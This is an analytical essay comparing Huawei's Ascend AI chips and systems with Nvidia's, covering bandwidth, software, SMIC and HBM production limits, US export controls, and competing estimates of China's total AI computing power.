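On a podcast in April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked why China couldn't just connect four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied with a thought experiment about two countries, each with computing power equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, concentrated in a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, of which only 50,000 are of that quality, and those are scattered. ChinaTalk argued that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation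 of frontier models, because Huaweiopolis would be weaker in numerical precision, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

Newer chips can work with less precise numbers, which take less time to move and multiply. ChinaTalk describes the INT8 and FP4 formats as calculating to eight and four digits, but the figures refer to bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, while four can represent only 16. Models still work surprisingly well at this lower precision, and a chip built for FP4 runs about twice as fast as it does at 8 bits. Studies usually count H100-equivalents at 8 bits, so they miss this speedup. That understates Nvidia's advantage over older Huawei chips, but the argument was already weakening by early 2026, when Huawei was mass-producing the FP4-capable 950PR.

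ChinaTalk's argument about memory bandwidth is weaker than it looks. It compares the 910C's 3.2 TB/s with 8 TB/s for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and concludes that much of Huaweiopolis's compute would sit idle waiting for data. But the two countries have equal compute, so the relevant measure is bandwidth per unit of compute. On Liao's figures, CloudMatrix has 4.1 TB/s for each petaFLOP/s and the NVL72 has 3.2. The H20s in Huaweiopolis would have an even higher ratio, since Nvidia cut their compute much more than their memory.

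Network bandwidth is the more serious problem. A model that fits on a few strong chips has to be spread over many weak ones, which must constantly exchange results over links much slower than their memory. For example, eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64 TB/s from memory but exchange only 14.4 TB/s with one another. In ordinary synchronous training, a slow network mostly wastes time because the chips wait for one another, although ChinaTalk says late updates could stop a model from learning at all.

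Six months earlier, by contrast, McGuire had said that when he and his colleagues in government modelled Chinese computing, they assumed China could combine chips without any loss, partly because the loss was hard to model. His case against Huawei did not depend on this loss, because he thought the company would make too few racks.

### Liao's reply and the larger SuperPoDs

Liao accepts nearly all of ChinaTalk's technical points but thinks it imagined the wrong system. That system, Huaweiopolis, consists mostly of old and repurposed chips on ordinary networks. It averages 0.29 H100-equivalents per chip, while a 910C equals about 0.8. Huawei, by contrast, designs the chips, links, memory pool and software together so that hundreds of processors can work as one machine. Liao also argues that because Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's system, a domestic one half as efficient could still find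 customers and improve with use.

CloudMatrix supports his point about networks. Each 910C has about 0.4 TB/s of link bandwidth, compared with 0.9 TB/s for a Blackwell chip, but it has more bandwidth relative to its compute. According to Epoch AI, any of the 384 chips can reach any other at full speed. In Nvidia's system, bandwidth drops about ninefold once data leaves the 72-chip rack.

Huawei's newer systems do not have that uniform network. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can have up to 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full machine. Data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but it does not publish the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how well the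 whole machine would train a single model.

Huawei has at least moved beyond announcements. In *华为全联接大会*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 董 (2026) describes a working Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026. It had 1,024 chips, the size of one pod, so it doesn't show how the system handles traffic between pods. 董 also reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of its 950 SuperPoDs. At full size, those would contain over 8 million chips, several times Huawei's yearly output. 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), from Tencent's technology news service, gives the same figure for all Ascend SuperPoDs, which is much more plausible.

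For the next model, the Atlas 960, Huawei plans to replace 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the chips. It says this will save more than 550 kW, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 consumes, and double the time between failures. The saving suggests how much electricity Huawei's systems use just to connect their chips.

Liao concedes that Huawei's system is unproven in large training runs and in sustained utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. CloudMatrix loses its lead over the NVL72 at 16-bit precision if its utilisation is less than 60 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's rack achieved 40 percent, for example, Huawei's would need at least 24 percent to match it. Liao offers no measurements from a long training run, so his essay shows that the design is sensible but not that it works at the scale frontier models need.

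### CUDA and CANN

Utilisation depends heavily on software. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2007 and has since built up libraries and a large community of users. Most AI developers now write in PyTorch, a higher-level framework, but their code still runs through CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips. Mary Clare McMahon's 2025 guest essay for ChinaTalk, *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, describes how Huawei is trying to get around this dependence.

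Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN. An adapter called torch_npu lets PyTorch programs run on CANN, but it sits outside PyTorch's main code, so a change to PyTorch can break the adapter without warning. Huawei also supports ONNX, a common file format that lets developers train a model on Nvidia chips and run it on Ascends, though some operations don't convert cleanly.

McMahon found many frustrated users. An intern who had spent six months with the 910B called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" and often couldn't find solutions online. Some problems required help from Huawei's engineers, whom the company also sends to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to rewrite code. People with problems are more likely to post, but the low traffic on Huawei's developer forums is consistent with the complaints.

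Patel, by contrast, told ChinaTalk that Huawei's software was better than that of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and that it treated PyTorch as a "first-class citizen". McMahon's account of torch_npu makes the PyTorch claim doubtful. Patel could still be right about AMD, since McMahon was comparing Huawei's software with Nvidia's, but he supported the claim with a list of features rather than a test.

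Training on Ascends has been harder. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source. It also gave the 950 hardware support for the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move Nvidia code to Ascends.

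By September 2026, Ascends were better established in running models than in training them. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. The same article says that leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia for training. Analysts cited in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also said that training often depends on American chips. DeepSeek's plan suggests that Huawei's CANN software is now good enough for a capable customer with a few models to optimise. Smaller firms that need to run whatever code they find may have more difficulty using it.

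### Peak speed and useful work

Published specifications are upper limits, and chips usually run well below their peak arithmetic speed. The specifications are therefore better evidence for McGuire's argument than for Patel's. If Huawei's own figures put its chips behind Nvidia's, Huawei's chips would need much better utilisation to catch up, and nobody has reported that. A lead in published specifications, like CloudMatrix's, could disappear in actual use.

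The few reports of real performance suggest that Ascends fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's chips do. Zhang (2024), in *Does NVIDIA Have a Future in China?*, translated a Chinese article that put the 910B at nearly 80 percent of an A100's performance, though the 910B was at least as fast on paper. McMahon relays an estimate from DeepSeek's engineers that a 910C can reach up to 60 percent of an H100's speed at running models, against 79 percent on paper. Both figures are second-hand and come without test conditions. If the 910C's shortfall of about a quarter carried over to a whole CloudMatrix, the system's 16-bit performance would fall from 1.7 to about 1.3 times the NVL72's.

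Software can matter more than any of these hardware differences. In a SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user.

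## How many AI chips China can make

The number of AI chips China can make depends on the machines in its fabs, how many wafers those machines can process, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

### Buying and copying tools

In April 2025 Patel told ChinaTalk that Huawei had bought about $8 billion of chipmaking equipment the year before. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the 2024 figure at $7.3 billion, up 27 percent from 2023, and ranked Huawei as the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei had bought almost nothing in 2022. These totals depend on which companies count as Huawei. Patel included several fabs that he said the US government treats as separate.

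SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, is one of the companies in dispute. O'Laughlin called it functionally an arm of Huawei. Patel said it had bought about $2.5 billion of equipment for an HBM fab, and that Huawei calibrated its own machines by running wafers through them and imported ones side by side. If so, imported machines both add capacity and give Huawei's engineers a standard to match. SiCarrier later raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. They also say Chinese firms stockpiled tools in the months after a new American control, before Japan or the Netherlands imposed a matching one, and that sometimes no matching control came.

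McGuire doubts that China can copy the most important machines. He told ChinaTalk that China was very good at building domestic supply chains, but that the one for advanced chipmaking was the hardest because China lacked the production equipment itself. He thought China could conceivably learn to make everything on earth except an EUV scanner.

So far the evidence on EUV supports him. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source, which it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a dimmer source means fewer wafers an hour. A scanner also needs mirrors, a stage and control systems that work together. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with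 ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years, and one suspected that the publicity was meant to persuade Washington that controls were pointless. Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged the same month that China still relied on DUV (*Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware*, 2026).

China has got further with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that domestic immersion scanners had entered production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship model also uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. SMIC's growth over the next few years therefore depends on scanners that ASML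 has already delivered or may still sell.

### Tool controls in late 2026

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department tried to close one route to those machines with a rule that applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule for a year that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even if the rule were in force, it might not cover a company that Huawei directs but owns less than half of.

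The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would apply to all of China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) says the bill targets immersion scanners and support for machines already in China, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The ban on support could have the quicker effect because it would also cover scanners that Chinese fabs have stockpiled.

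*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The bill was still a proposal on 4 December, when *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quoted the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling it "extremely unwise".

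### 200,000 chips or 805,000

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's most advanced lines, at 7 nm and below, would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department had said that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire acknowledged the uncertainty but was inclined to trust the government's number.

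Both figures are compatible with the same fabs. McGuire gave ChinaTalk a generous and a pessimistic set of assumptions about yields and about the share of wafers that goes to Ascends rather than phones. About 80 dies the size of the 910C's fit on a wafer, and each 910C needs two. A full year at 45,000 wafers a month would then produce:

| | Generous | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers used for Ascends | 50% | 25% |
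| Dies that work | 30% | 10% |
| Chips that survive packaging | 75% | 50% |
| Finished 910Cs | 2.4 million | 270,000 |

The pessimistic case comes close to Commerce's figure, so the dispute is mostly about yield and allocation, and neither side has published direct evidence on them. Phones probably don't take most of the wafers. McGuire says SMIC makes more than 50 million phone chips a year. With 137 mm² dies and a 70 percent yield, that would take about 13,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the capacity.

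Patel and his colleagues made one obvious mistake in arguing for the higher number. They wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. The claim would be correct if they meant millions a year.

Huawei's stock of more than 2.9 million illicit TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025, with plenty to spare for packaging failures. Patel and colleagues count about 1.3 million Ascends shipped in those years, containing roughly 2 million dies. SMIC certainly made some of those dies.

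Commerce's number could therefore be about right for chips with SMIC dies, but it was too low for Huawei's total sales. The market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2025 alone, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

### McGuire's wafer sum

McGuire also calculated what Huawei would need to match Nvidia in 2027. He expected Nvidia to make 7 to 8 million chips that year, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best:

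7.5 million × 26 ≈ 200 million Huawei chips

On his generous yields, a wafer with 80 dies gives 18 finished chips if each chip has one die:

200 million ÷ (80 × 0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 11 million wafers

TSMC's entire output is about 17 million wafers a year, so McGuire concluded that China could not do it.

McGuire left out his own assumption that only half the wafers would go to Ascends. Including it doubles the requirement to 22 million wafers, more than TSMC makes. Using two dies per chip, as in the 910C, would double it again, although the 950's two smaller dies together take up only about as much of a wafer as one 910C die. McGuire said that on his pessimistic yields, China would need capacity equal to all of TSMC's, devoted to Ascends. By the same method, it would need 50 million wafers, about three times TSMC's output.

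On current schedules, Nvidia's lead in 2027 looks closer to a factor of 9 than 26, which reduces the requirement to about 66 million chips and 3.6 million wafers. At 80,000 wafers a month, SMIC could process just under a million in 2027. McGuire's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin than with his original numbers.

Schneider asked McGuire whether matching Nvidia was the right test, given that Nvidia sells to the whole world. McGuire conceded that if China concentrated its chips in a single company, it might support one real competitor in its own market. That would take far fewer wafers than matching Nvidia, and the calculation doesn't rule it out.

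### Why memory became the tighter limit

Patel and colleagues argued that by the end of 2025 Huawei would run short of HBM before it ran short of processor dies. Chinese buyers had accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

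Some HBM also reached China later inside packaged products. Once the stockpile was gone, Huawei would depend mostly on CXMT. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million with unlimited memory.

CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory, more than 250,000 wafers a month, but turning it into HBM takes extra equipment, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's figures, puts the capacity CXMT devotes to HBM at only 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

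Patel and his colleagues saw support for their view in trade talks, where Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but not those on lithography or on access to TSMC. This is suggestive, but Beijing may also have based its request on what it thought Washington would grant.

Patel and his colleagues were right about Chinese HBM in 2026 but underestimated Huawei's output. They expected Huawei to make fewer Ascend chips than in 2025 if smuggling stopped, but TechNode reports that it shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. Huawei avoided part of the HBM shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR, probably similar to the LPDDR in phones and laptops. Patel and his colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts.

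Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 from each source of memory. The last column below converts its chip numbers using each chip's speed.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

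Chips with Chinese HBM contribute only about a seventh of the computing power. Their number, 240,000, is close to what Patel and his colleagues predicted, although the cheaper version of the 950DT needs only four stacks. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

On the same numbers, wafers do not appear to have been the main constraint. At the generous yields McGuire assumes, 1.07 million 950s would need about 66,000 wafers, roughly an eighth of a year's output at 45,000 wafers a month. Wafers might still be the main constraint for SMIC's other customers, since Huawei's rivals need the same production lines, and they would be for Huawei too if yields were much lower.

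Memory should matter less over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times the computing power Huawei would have if it relied only on Chinese HBM. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Better processors would then help Huawei more than additional HBM.

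### ChinaTalk's two counts

Zakaria's 2026 count of China's AI computing for ChinaTalk had four parts, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The parts add up to 2.84 million, although Corvino's companion article gives a total of about 2.7 million. Legal purchases are fairly easy to estimate from company accounts. Zakaria estimated smuggling and rentals by running thousands of simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. Reports of one alleged $2.6 billion smuggling scheme raised his estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

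His overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million matches the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all go the same way, so a true 90 percent range would be narrower. But a wrong assumption that affects several parts at once could still put the true number outside it.

Because of the TSMC dies, China manufactured at most the 904,000 chips that came from Chinese designers. About 700,000 of those were Huawei Ascends, and the stock of TSMC dies was large enough to supply all of them. If it did, only the other designers' chips, 7 percent of the total, would count as made in China. The share made in China is therefore between 7 and 32 percent.

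Rented computing, the largest part, may shrink. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept advanced chip orders from designers the US has not approved. Huawei got its TSMC dies through such orders.

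Corvino started from demand instead. He estimated for ChinaTalk that running China's AI services keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy. Dividing by 55 percent, to allow for chips waiting for requests, gave 431,000. He added 128,000 for training and got about 558,000 after rounding. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China had acquired were in use:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

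Zakaria and Corvino worked independently in the sense that they did not compare numbers until they had finished. Their close match is still weak confirmation because it depends on the 20 percent, which Corvino took from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. At 15 percent, he would have got 3.7 million.

He also seems to have counted some idle chips twice. He defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests. By that definition, he should have divided only the number of chips at work, about 237,000 plus perhaps 40,000 for training, by 20 percent. That gives 1.4 million, which is below the bottom of Zakaria's range.

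A reader's comment under Zakaria's article provides a better check. The reader cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, but doesn't specify the precision officials used. The figure equals about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision, which is not far from the 1.8 million that Zakaria's estimate implies excluding rented computing, but only 0.8 million at 8-bit.

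### Outselling Nvidia in China

Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and the average Nvidia chip is six to seven times as powerful. But in September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

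Both can be true because Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide production, and Nvidia sells only a small part of that in China. American export controls and pressure from Chinese officials to buy domestic chips have held down Nvidia's sales there. Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China again, but ServerNews reports that they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue.

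Xu's claim itself is still uncertain. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC figures reported by TechNode. But Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year while Huawei's had risen by up to 90 percent, so Huawei could have overtaken Nvidia by September. Xu might also have meant revenue rather than units. He acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect, and that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China.
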